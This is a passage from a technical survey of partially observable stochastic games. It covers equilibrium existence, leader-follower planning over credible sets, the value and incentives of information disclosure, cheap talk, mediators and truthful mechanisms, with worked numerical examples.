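The radio example shows why it is hard to prove that an equilibrium exists. Suppose device 2 transmits in the first of two stages while device 1 stays silent. Device 2 then has a new packet with probability 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues compute an equilibrium for the last stage. If the public belief that device 1 has a packet is below 2/3, both devices transmit whenever they can. Otherwise, device 2 stays silent and lets device 1 transmit.

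With $q = 0.5$, the belief after silence is exactly 2/3 when $\beta = 1/2$. If $\beta$ is 1/2 or lower, device 1's expected payoff when it has a packet is 1. If $\beta$ is slightly higher, both devices transmit and that expected payoff drops to 0. A tiny change in the first-stage rule can therefore change the last-stage payoff by 1, but the standard existence proof requires payoffs to vary continuously with strategies.

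Ouyang and colleagues prove that equilibria built on public information exist in games where an agent's private information doesn't affect its own reward and actions don't affect the state. These games include cheap talk, where agents send messages that have no direct effect on payoffs. In the equilibrium they construct, everyone ignores their private information. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information* (2018) proves that a related type of equilibrium exists in zero-sum games and in some special cases with mixed interests.

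The kind of equilibrium that Ouyang and colleagues studied does not always exist, though they conjectured that it does. *Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) reports a counterexample that Tang and co-authors found in 2023.

This conflicts with Vasal (2020). *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* claims to prove that such an equilibrium exists when players see their own types and everyone's actions. The proof has a gap because it assumes that if every strategy in a sequence treats any two histories with the same public belief alike, the limit does too.

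To see why this can fail, suppose player 2 always responds differently to two actions of player 1, which is allowed as long as the actions reveal different things about player 1's type. Now let these actions reveal less and less. In the limit they reveal nothing, so both lead to the same belief, but player 2 still responds to them differently. The limit therefore lacks the required property.

Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by summarising information in ways that don't depend on strategies, such as keeping only the latest observation or counting how often an agent took an action. They give one condition under which an equilibrium exists when all agents use such summaries, and a second that ensures the summaries preserve the payoffs of every Nash and sequential equilibrium (sequential equilibrium is stricter than perfect Bayesian equilibrium). They leave open whether any strategy-dependent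 summary can offer either guarantee.

### Equilibria that the method misses

Even when belief-based equilibria exist, other equilibria may be better. Ouyang and colleagues point to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players can sustain cooperation by punishing past defections. Those defections give no information about a hidden state, so a strategy that depends only on the public belief can't respond to them.

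Restricting players to belief-based strategies can lower their total payoff, even in a two-stage game. Suppose player 1 first chooses publicly whether to give up 0.4 so that player 2 receives 1.5. The players then choose between two equilibria, with payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they agree to play the first after a gift and the second otherwise, player 1 gives the gift and the final payoffs are (0.6, 1.5). With belief-based strategies, the players must act the same way in the second stage whether or not there was a gift, so player 1 has no reason to give one and their payoffs add up to at most 1.

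The game may therefore have other equilibria even when the recursion has a unique solution. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) finds a single belief-based equilibrium under certain assumptions, but notes that the game may have several other Nash equilibria.

### Cutting histories to a finite window

Over an infinite horizon, the number of possible public beliefs is usually infinite, and private histories may grow without limit. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, from April 2026, keeps only the last $\ell$ additions to the public history and to each private history. This produces a finite stochastic game whose states are windows of public information and whose actions are rules for choosing a move based on a window of private information. Such a game always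 has a stationary equilibrium, which the agents can use in the original game.

The paper still assumes that public beliefs don't depend on strategies, so it doesn't cover signalling of the kind in the radio example. It also requires old information to become less important over time. Let $f(\ell)$ bound the error that truncation causes in the public belief, let $f_i(\ell)$ bound the error in agent $i$'s private belief, and let $g(\ell)$ bound the error in predicting new public information. All three must shrink to zero as the window grows. If no reward exceeds $\bar r$ in size, no agent can gain more than

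$$\varepsilon(\ell) = \frac{2\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[4f(\ell) + 4\gamma g(\ell) + \max_i f_i(\ell)\Big]$$

by deviating from the resulting strategies.

The paper has no experiments, but it works out an example in which all players receive the same noisy signal about a global state. One player's actions influence that state, and the other players have private local states that are redrawn at random at every stage. In this example, $g$ is zero and the other errors are at most $\alpha^\ell$ for some $\alpha < 1$, so the bound falls geometrically in $\ell$.

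However, the bound is large for short windows. With $\bar r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, it is $1{,}000 \times 0.5^\ell$. For windows of five stages or fewer, it exceeds 20, the largest possible difference between two payoffs, so it is uninformative. Getting it below 0.1 takes 14 stages. If each stage adds one binary action and one binary signal to the public history, there are about 268 million possible public windows of that length.

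In this example, $\alpha$ is a measure of how much the current global state affects the next, multiplied by the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same signal in different states. More accurate signals raise that ratio and can push $\alpha$ above 1, where the guarantee no longer applies. Liu and Zhang's condition, by contrast, requires observations to be informative.

### Commitment brings back a single planner

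In a leader-follower game, the follower only responds to the policy that the leader has committed to. The leader can therefore plan alone, with its own payoff as the single objective. Announcing a policy is part of this game's rules, so it doesn't create the false equilibria that it can in a zero-sum game with simultaneous moves.

The leader still can't plan by ordinary backward induction, as the centipede game shows. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to continue. In a standard four-move version, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first:

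| Where the game ends | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Leader takes at move 1 | 1, 0 |
| Follower takes at move 2 | 0, 2 |
| Leader takes at move 3 | 3, 1 |
| Follower takes at move 4 | 2, 4 |
| Nobody takes | 5, 3 |

Under backward induction, the follower would take at move 4, so the leader prefers to take at move 3. The follower therefore prefers to take at move 2, and the leader takes at move 1 and gets 1. But a leader who commits to continuing gets 2, because the follower waits until move 4. In backward induction, the leader's choice at move 3 is settled without accounting for its effect on the follower's choice at move 2.

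*On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) proves that this failure can occur even when the recursion uses the follower's correct long-term payoffs. The follower responds to the whole policy, so the leader can't judge the rule for one stage separately from the rest.

### Planning over sets of responses

In the model of Dibangoye and colleagues, both players see the current state at every stage, but neither sees the other's actions unless the state reveals them. Each player's private history therefore consists of its own past actions. The occupancy state depends on both players' rules, but the leader doesn't know while planning which rules the follower will choose.

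The leader's planning state is a set of occupancy states, one for each sequence of rules the follower might have used so far. Dibangoye and colleagues call this a credible set. When the leader adds a rule for the next stage, the planner combines it with every possible follower rule and updates every occupancy state in the set. The new set depends only on the old one and the leader's rule, so the transition is deterministic.

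The planner waits until the last stage to decide how the follower responds. Let $G_L(o)$ and $G_F(o)$ be the total expected payoffs of the leader and the follower in occupancy state $o$. The value of a final credible set $c$ is

$$R(c) = \max\Big\{ G_L(o) : o \in \arg\max_{o' \in c} G_F(o') \Big\}.$$

The follower chooses the outcomes that are best for itself, and the leader gets the best of these for itself. For the centipede game above, the final sets look like this:

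| Leader's policy | Follower takes at move 2 | Follower waits until move 4 | Follower never takes | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take at move 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Continue, then take at move 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0 |
| Always continue | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | 2 |
| Continue, then take at move 3 with probability 2/3 | 0, 2 | 2.67, 2 | 3.67, 1.67 | 2.67 |

The last policy is the leader's best. It makes the follower indifferent between taking at move 2 and waiting until move 4, so the follower waits under the tie-breaking rule.

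Dibangoye and colleagues prove that this reduction is lossless, using their own version of the three tests. To keep the sets small, they also remove an occupancy state if another gives the same belief about the current state, with rewards so far that are at least as high for both players and higher for one. They justify this for leaders whose rules depend only on the current state. If the leader's later rules also depend on the past, the two occupancy states may have different futures, so the argument doesn't directly apply.

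### Hardness, error bounds and measured gains

The leader's problem is still hard after the reduction. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that finding the leader's best policy is NP-hard even when the policy's rules can't randomise and depend only on the current state. Their algorithm computes values for a sample of credible sets and chooses each rule by solving a mixed-integer programme.

They also bound the loss from using a sample, arguing that the leader's value changes only slightly between similar credible sets. The centipede game is a counterexample. If the leader takes at move 3 with probability 0.67 instead of 2/3, the occupancy states hardly change, but the follower now does better by taking at move 2, and the leader's payoff falls from 2.67 to 0. The leader can avoid this loss by choosing a probability slightly below 2/3, but the error bound is unreliable for games like this one.

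The experiments compare a leader who can use the whole history, a leader who uses only the current state, and backward induction. These are the leader's values over six stages, with run times in seconds. The centipede game in these tests differs from the one above, where the leader can't get more than 2.67.

| Game | Whole history | Current state only | Backward induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 4.67 (3.68 s) | 4.67 (0.11 s) | 1 (0.17 s) |
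| Match | 0 (0.03 s) | −2,000 (0.03 s) | −2,000 (0.03 s) |
| Tiger | 120 (0.45 s) | 120 (0.30 s) | 120 (0.20 s) |
| Shared radio channel | 5.93 (208.6 s) | 5.93 (0.59 s) | 5.93 (0.09 s) |
| Patrolling | 0 (66.23 s) | 0 (4.0 s) | 0 (0.14 s) |

In the centipede game, planning over credible sets beats backward induction, but remembering the history adds nothing. The leader needs to remember the history only in Match. In the other three games, where the players' interests are fully aligned or fully opposed, backward induction finds the same value as planning with the whole history, and on the radio channel it is about 2,000 times faster. Two older exact methods, one that enumerates the follower's policies and one that encodes the whole game as a single mixed-integer programme, exceeded the ten-minute limit in every game when played for three or more stages.

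## What disclosure does to payoffs, and whether agents will disclose

Full disclosure reduces any POSG to a game in which all agents share one belief, but it can change the agents' payoffs and behavior. A team that communicates without penalty can't lower its payoff by disclosing, but opponents and agents with mixed interests can. An agent that expects a lower payoff from disclosure has a reason to stay silent or lie.

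### Why a team cannot lose

An agent that hears what the others observed can always ignore it. Every joint policy of the original game is therefore still available after disclosure, and it earns the team the same payoff. If $\Pi$ is the set of joint policies without disclosure, $\Pi^D$ the larger set with it, and $J$ the team's expected payoff, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^D} J(\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi).$$

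Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse*, give the same reason why more information cannot hurt a single decision-maker. They build on Blackwell's theorem that signal A is at least as useful as signal B in every single-agent problem exactly when adding noise to A can produce B.

The inequality compares the best policies, so a team that coordinates badly can still score lower after disclosing. At $p = -20$, disclosing their signals lets the rescuers score 6 instead of 0, but it also allows an equilibrium with an expected score of −6. In that equilibrium, both enter the wrong door when the signals agree and both go left when the signals disagree. Neither rescuer wants to switch alone, because splitting up scores −20.

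The information must also stay within the team. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2021) studies teams that face an adversary. An adversary who sees a player's action can infer as much from it as the player's teammates can, so the team has to weigh coordination against secrecy.

### What an opponent can do with the information

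In a zero-sum game, the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee is the maximum over its own policies of the minimum over the opponent's. More information gives a player more policies to choose from, so this guarantee can't fall when player 1 learns more and can't rise when the opponent does. When both players disclose, the net effect depends on the game.

Pęski found the exact condition under which one information structure is better for a player than another in every finite zero-sum game. It must be possible to make the two structures identical by adding noise to that player's signal in the better structure and to the opponent's signal in the worse one. If each player knows something the other doesn't, neither mutual disclosure nor no disclosure meets this condition relative to the other.

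A game that Aumann and Maschler analysed in the 1960s shows how much a player can lose. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents it with these payoffs to the row player, which the column player loses:

| | Table A: Left | Table A: Right | Table B: Left | Table B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two tables are equally likely, and only the row player learns which one applies. If they play once, the row player chooses Top in table A and Bottom in table B. The column player has to guess, so the row player expects a payoff of 1/2. If the row player had to disclose the table first, the column player would choose Right in A and Left in B, and the row player would get 0.

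Now suppose they play the same table repeatedly. Both see every action, but the column player doesn't see the payoffs, which would reveal the table. If the row player uses the information at the first stage, the expected payoff there is 1/2, but the choice reveals the table and the row player gets nothing afterwards. The row player can instead act as if neither player knew the table. Averaged over the tables, the payoff is 1/2 for (Top, Left), 1/2 for (Bottom, Right), and 0 otherwise, so choosing each row with probability 1/2, whatever the table, guarantees an expected 1/4 per stage. In a very long game, no strategy guarantees more.

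### How much to reveal through play

To see why 1/4 is the limit, let $q$ be the column player's probability for table A, and let $u(q)$ be the value of one play in which neither player knows the table. Here $u(q) = q(1-q)$. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value is $\operatorname{cav} u$ evaluated at the prior, where $\operatorname{cav} u$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$.

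When the row player's choice depends on the table, that choice shifts $q$. But these shifts average out to zero, and $q$ can't keep making large moves. Renault proves a bound that, for a prior of 1/2, limits the average move per stage to $1/(2\sqrt{T})$ over $T$ stages, or 0.05 over 100 stages. Once $q$ has almost stopped moving, the row player is hardly using its information and earns about $u(q)$. Over a long game, it can therefore earn at most an average of $u$ over beliefs that average to the prior. The highest such average is $\operatorname{cav} u$. In this game $u$ is concave, so spreading the beliefs out only lowers the average.

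Two other games from Renault's chapter have different answers. In one, the row player gets −1 for the combination of Bottom and Right in table A, −1 for Top and Left in table B, and 0 otherwise. The row player can avoid every loss by choosing Top in A and Bottom in B, and so can reveal the table without lowering their payoff. The other game has three columns, with rows (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2) in table A and (0, 4, −2) and (0, 4, 2) in table B.

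| Game | Ignore the information | Reveal the table | Best long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| The game with losses | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| The game with three columns | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the three-column game, the row player should reveal part of what it knows. It picks Top with probability 3/4 in table A and 1/4 in table B, and then plays the chosen row forever. After seeing Top, the column player assigns probability 3/4 to table A. The three columns then give the row player 3, 1 and 1 on average, so the column player can't hold the row player's average payoff below 1. After Bottom, the same is true with the tables reversed.

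These results are fairly robust. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) proves that the informed player can still guarantee $\operatorname{cav} u$ under many long-run payoff criteria other than the average, although the uninformed player may no longer be able to prevent the informed player from getting more. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) lets the state change during play, and the informed player still has no incentive to reveal anything when $u(q) = q(1-q)$.

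*Using or Hiding Private Information?* (Jacquemet and Koessler, 2011) reports a laboratory test of the original example, with all payoffs multiplied by ten and between one and five stages. Over five stages, using the information every time guarantees an average of only 1, while ignoring it until the last stage, when revealing it can no longer reduce later payoffs, guarantees 3. Informed subjects used their information too openly when they should have hidden it. Even so, their average payoff stayed above the long-run value of 2.5, so having the information never hurt them.

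### News that hurts everyone

When interests are mixed, information can make every agent worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel repeat a card-guessing example by Bassan and co-authors. Player 1 guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and player 2 then guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets \$2. Otherwise, whoever is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, player 2 contradicts player 1, and each gets \$3 on average. When both know it, they both name the true colour and each get \$2.

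If only player 2 knows the colour, it always names the colour correctly, while player 1 is right half the time. Player 2 then expects \$4 and player 1 expects \$1. If the colour were disclosed before player 1 guesses, each would get \$2. Player 2 therefore prefers not to disclose it, and the total payoff is also higher without disclosure, at \$5 rather than \$4.

In a more practical example, involving insurance, Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward*, argues that risk-averse traders would pay to keep the future state of the world secret until they have traded. Suppose one farmer will harvest 200 units of corn in a wet year and 80 in a dry year, while another will harvest 80 in a wet year and 200 in a dry year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and a farmer who eats $c$ units has utility $\log c$, as in Hirshleifer's calculations.

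If nobody knows the weather, the farmers agree to share the harvest, and each eats 140 whatever happens. If a forecaster announces the weather before they make the agreement, the farmer with the good harvest refuses to share. Each then eats 200 or 80 with equal probability, which is worth as much to them as a certain

$$\sqrt{200 \times 80} \approx 126.5.$$

Each farmer would give up as much as 13.5 units to prevent the announcement. The announcement does no harm if it comes after they have signed a binding agreement. If they could still change what they planted, it would also have a benefit, which might outweigh the lost insurance.

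*The Two Faces of Information* models both effects of public information, which helps people prepare for shocks but weakens the insurance they can get from one another. The paper derives conditions under which even free and precise information is undesirable. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) covers games more generally and gives conditions under which a change can leave all players less informed but better off.

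An individual may still want information that is useless to the group. In Hirshleifer's main example, all traders own the same things, so a public announcement leaves their expected utility at 9.54. A single trader who learns the state in secret can raise its own to 10.21, or to 10.88 by speculating before the news becomes public. After trading, the speculator wants everyone to hear the news, because prices will then move in its favour. An agent can therefore have a reason to hide an observation at first and announce it later.

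### What agents say when nobody can check

Full disclosure assumes that agents truthfully announce what they observed. If others can't check the announcements, what agents announce depends on how closely their interests agree. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with Crawford and Sobel's 1982 result. A sender knows a state $\theta$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A receiver hears the sender's message and chooses a number. The receiver wants the number to equal $\theta$, while the sender wants it to equal $\theta + b$.

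In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of $N$ intervals contains $\theta$, and $N$ must satisfy $2bN(N-1) < 1$. A bias of $b = 0.05$ allows at most three intervals, and a bias of 0.1 allows two. With two intervals and a bias of 0.1, the sender reports only whether $\theta$ is below 0.3. If it is, the receiver chooses 0.15, and otherwise 0.65. At $\theta = 0.3$ the sender would like 0.4, which is halfway between these choices, so it is indifferent between them and has no reason to lie. With a bias of 0.25 or more, messages carry no information, however many the channel allows.

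A sender who can commit to a reporting policy may do better by adding noise than by revealing the truth. Garrido-Merchán's example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Three in ten defendants are guilty, so an investigation that reveals the truth leads to convictions in 30% of cases. Suppose the investigation instead reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. A "guilty" report then makes guilt exactly 50% likely, and the prosecutor wins 60% of cases. The mathematics is the same as in the repeated game, because the prosecutor also chooses a spread of beliefs for the judge that averages to the prior.

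### A mediator who hears private reports

Agents who won't tell each other the truth may still tell it to a mediator. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, describe the standard arrangement. At each stage, every agent privately reports its latest observation and its previous action. The mediator then privately recommends an action to each agent. The agents remain free to lie or to disobey, so the mediator needs a plan under which no agent gains by doing either.

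For a single stage, let $m(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the joint action $a$ after the reports $h$, and let $r_i(h,a)$ be agent $i$'s expected reward. The plan must satisfy

$$\sum_{h_{-i},\,a} \Pr(h_{-i} \mid h_i)\, m(a \mid h_i, h_{-i})\, r_i(h, a) \;\ge\; \sum_{h_{-i},\,a} \Pr(h_{-i} \mid h_i)\, m(a \mid h_i', h_{-i})\, r_i\big(h, (d(a_i), a_{-i})\big)$$

for every true history $h_i$, every false report $h_i'$ and every way $d$ of replacing the recommended action with another. The subscript $-i$ refers to the other agents. The condition also rules out combining a lie with disobedience, which can be profitable even if neither is profitable alone. All these inequalities are linear in $m$, so a linear programme can find the best plan.

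According to the revelation principle, no way of communicating can achieve more than having agents report what they know to a mediator, who tells each agent what to do. Forges proved this in 1986 for Nash equilibria of games with several stages. In any equilibrium with a complicated protocol, each agent could instead have an assistant run the protocol on its behalf. The agent would tell the assistant what it knows, and the assistant would tell it what to do. No agent gains by misleading an assistant that is already carrying out the agent's best strategy. Merging the assistants and the protocol into one mediator leaves the outcome unchanged and gives the agents fewer ways to deviate than they had under the original protocol.

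A Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Sequential equilibrium excludes such threats, and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle can then fail. In their example, player 1 chooses A, B or C and gains 1 if its choice differs from the mediator's. Player 2 must punish any mismatch to deter it. But player 2 is willing to punish only if it is certain that player 1 chose C, which is always a bad choice, and then saw a particular one of two equally likely signals. After choosing C by mistake, player 1 would lie about its signal to avoid punishment, so player 2 can never be certain.

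An extra message solves the problem. The mediator very occasionally gives player 1 a "free pass", a promise that player 1's later reports will almost certainly have no consequences. Player 1 can then report a mistake honestly. When player 2 receives a recommendation to punish, it can believe that this rare chain of events has happened. The mediator never sends a free pass in equilibrium, but it must be able to send one.

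The failure matters less for computation than it might seem. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that an outcome is possible in sequential equilibrium, with some form of communication, exactly when it is possible in a Nash equilibrium where agents report honestly, follow recommendations and avoid "codominated" actions. Myerson defined these in 1986 as actions that no belief consistent with an agent's own information could justify if the others will also avoid such actions in future. The ordinary revelation principle still holds for sequential equilibrium if agents have hidden information but take no hidden actions, or take hidden actions but have no hidden information.

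### How the mediator differs from the planner

The mediator collects the agents' private histories first and sends only an action, whereas the central planner has to choose rules without seeing any private history. The mediator therefore avoids choosing among an exponential number of rules, but it needs the agents to report their histories honestly.

Members of a team lose nothing by reporting honestly, so a mediator can earn the rescuers as much as full disclosure would. In the Aumann-Maschler example, a mediator can't push the row player's expected payoff from a single play below 1/2, because the row player can send a meaningless report and still expect that much.

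The mediator also differs from full disclosure because it can withhold information. In a standard game of chicken, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Suppose a mediator tells both to swerve half the time, and otherwise tells one, chosen at random, to drive straight and the other to swerve. A driver told to swerve then believes that the other will swerve with probability 2/3 and expects 14/3 from either action, so has no reason to disobey. If the mediator announced both recommendations, a driver told to swerve would drive straight on learning that the other had also been told to swerve. Garrido-Merchán calculates that private recommendations raise the drivers' expected total payoff to 10.5, compared with 9.33 in the equilibrium where they randomise independently.

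This mediator receives no reports, so its plan is a correlated equilibrium, a special case of the arrangement above. In *Value-Set Iteration*, Gan and Majumdar (2025) compute nearly optimal plans of this kind for games that last forever and in which everything becomes common knowledge after each stage. For each state, their algorithm keeps a set of payoff combinations that the mediator could still deliver, rather than a single value, so the mediator can reward or punish agents for what they did earlier. For a fixed number of agents, accuracy and discount factor, the running time is polynomial if agents will obey despite a small incentive not to. If they won't, even getting within a constant factor of the best plan is NP-hard.

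### Paying agents to tell the truth

The mediator has more options if it can pay or charge the agents. Suppose two devices with separate owners want one transmission slot, which is worth 5 to device 1's owner and 3 to device 2's. If the mediator gives the slot for free to whichever owner reports the higher value, both will exaggerate.

One solution is to pay each owner whatever the others gain from the decision. Owner 1 gets a slot worth 5, so owner 2 receives a payment of 5. Each owner's total now equals the total value of the decision. Both therefore want the mediator to make the best decision and have no reason to mislead it, but somebody has to fund the payment.

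A pivot mechanism instead charges owner 1 the value that owner 2 loses by not getting the slot, which is 3. Owner 1 keeps 2, the amount its presence adds to the total. Owner 2 pays nothing, and if it exaggerated to win the slot, it would pay 5 for something it values at 3.

Over several stages, a decision also affects what the agents can do later. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extend the charge to cover this. If $W$ is the highest total payoff available from now on and $W_{-i}$ is the most the others could get without agent $i$, then agent $i$ expects to keep

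$$W - W_{-i}.$$

Bergemann and Välimäki prove that agents want to report truthfully and to keep participating after every history. They assume that the agents' private information is independent and that each agent's information affects only its own payoff, a condition called private values.

*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) also uses private values to get truthful reports and an efficient plan, but its first mechanism needs outside money. To balance the budget, the paper adds the assumption that one agent's private information doesn't directly affect the distribution of another's. Balancing is harder over several stages because agents learn about one another from earlier decisions, so a payment that made honesty worthwhile at the start may not do so later. Both papers assume that each agent values money at a constant rate.

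Private values are a restrictive assumption in a POSG, where agents often observe the same hidden state. Suppose two companies have each surveyed part of an oil field, and company 1's results affect the field's expected value to company 2. If the mediator pays company 1 according to company 2's gain, it must estimate that gain partly from company 1's report, so company 1 can increase its payment by lying. In a zero-sum game, payments serve no purpose because every plan has the same total payoff.

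### Disclosing evidence

Agents can sometimes prove what they observed. An agent with evidence can withhold it but can't fake a different observation, so a mediator has fewer lies to deter. Grossman and Milgrom each published an argument in 1981 that evidence can lead agents to disclose voluntarily.

Suppose each seller knows the quality of their product, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and can prove it for free. Buyers pay the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, so sellers with quality above 50 would prove it. Buyers would then expect only 25 from a silent seller, so sellers above 25 would disclose as well. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers assume that a silent seller's product has quality 0.

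The argument needs buyers to be sure that the seller has evidence. If only half of sellers do, silence may be innocent. Let $x$ be the quality, as a fraction of 100, at which a seller with evidence is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. Buyers' estimate after silence must then equal $x$:

$$x = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5x \times 0.5x}{0.5 + 0.5x}\,,$$

where the second term of the numerator is to be read as the probability $0.5x$ of a seller hiding evidence times the average quality $0.5x$ of such sellers. The solution is $x = \sqrt{2} - 1$, so sellers below about 41 hide their evidence. Even if 90% of sellers have evidence, those below 24 stay silent. A cost of disclosure has a similar effect. If every seller has evidence but proving it costs 10, sellers below 20 don't bother.

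Sellers must also all want buyers to believe the same thing. In the Aumann-Maschler example, a row player in table A wants the column player to expect table B, and vice versa. Suppose the row player could prove which table applies but always stays silent, and the column player mixes evenly. The row player then gets 1/2 in either table and would get 0 by disclosing. Neither type of row player wants the column player to know its type, so both stay silent and their silence reveals nothing.

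When the argument holds, disclosure may leave everyone worse off. Suppose that, before the two farmers agree to share, the one who does well in wet years can prove what the weather will be. In a wet year, this farmer discloses and keeps all 200 units. The other farmer therefore takes silence to mean a dry year and refuses to share. The insurance disappears in both wet and dry years, so before the forecast arrives, both farmers would prefer that nobody could obtain the forecast.
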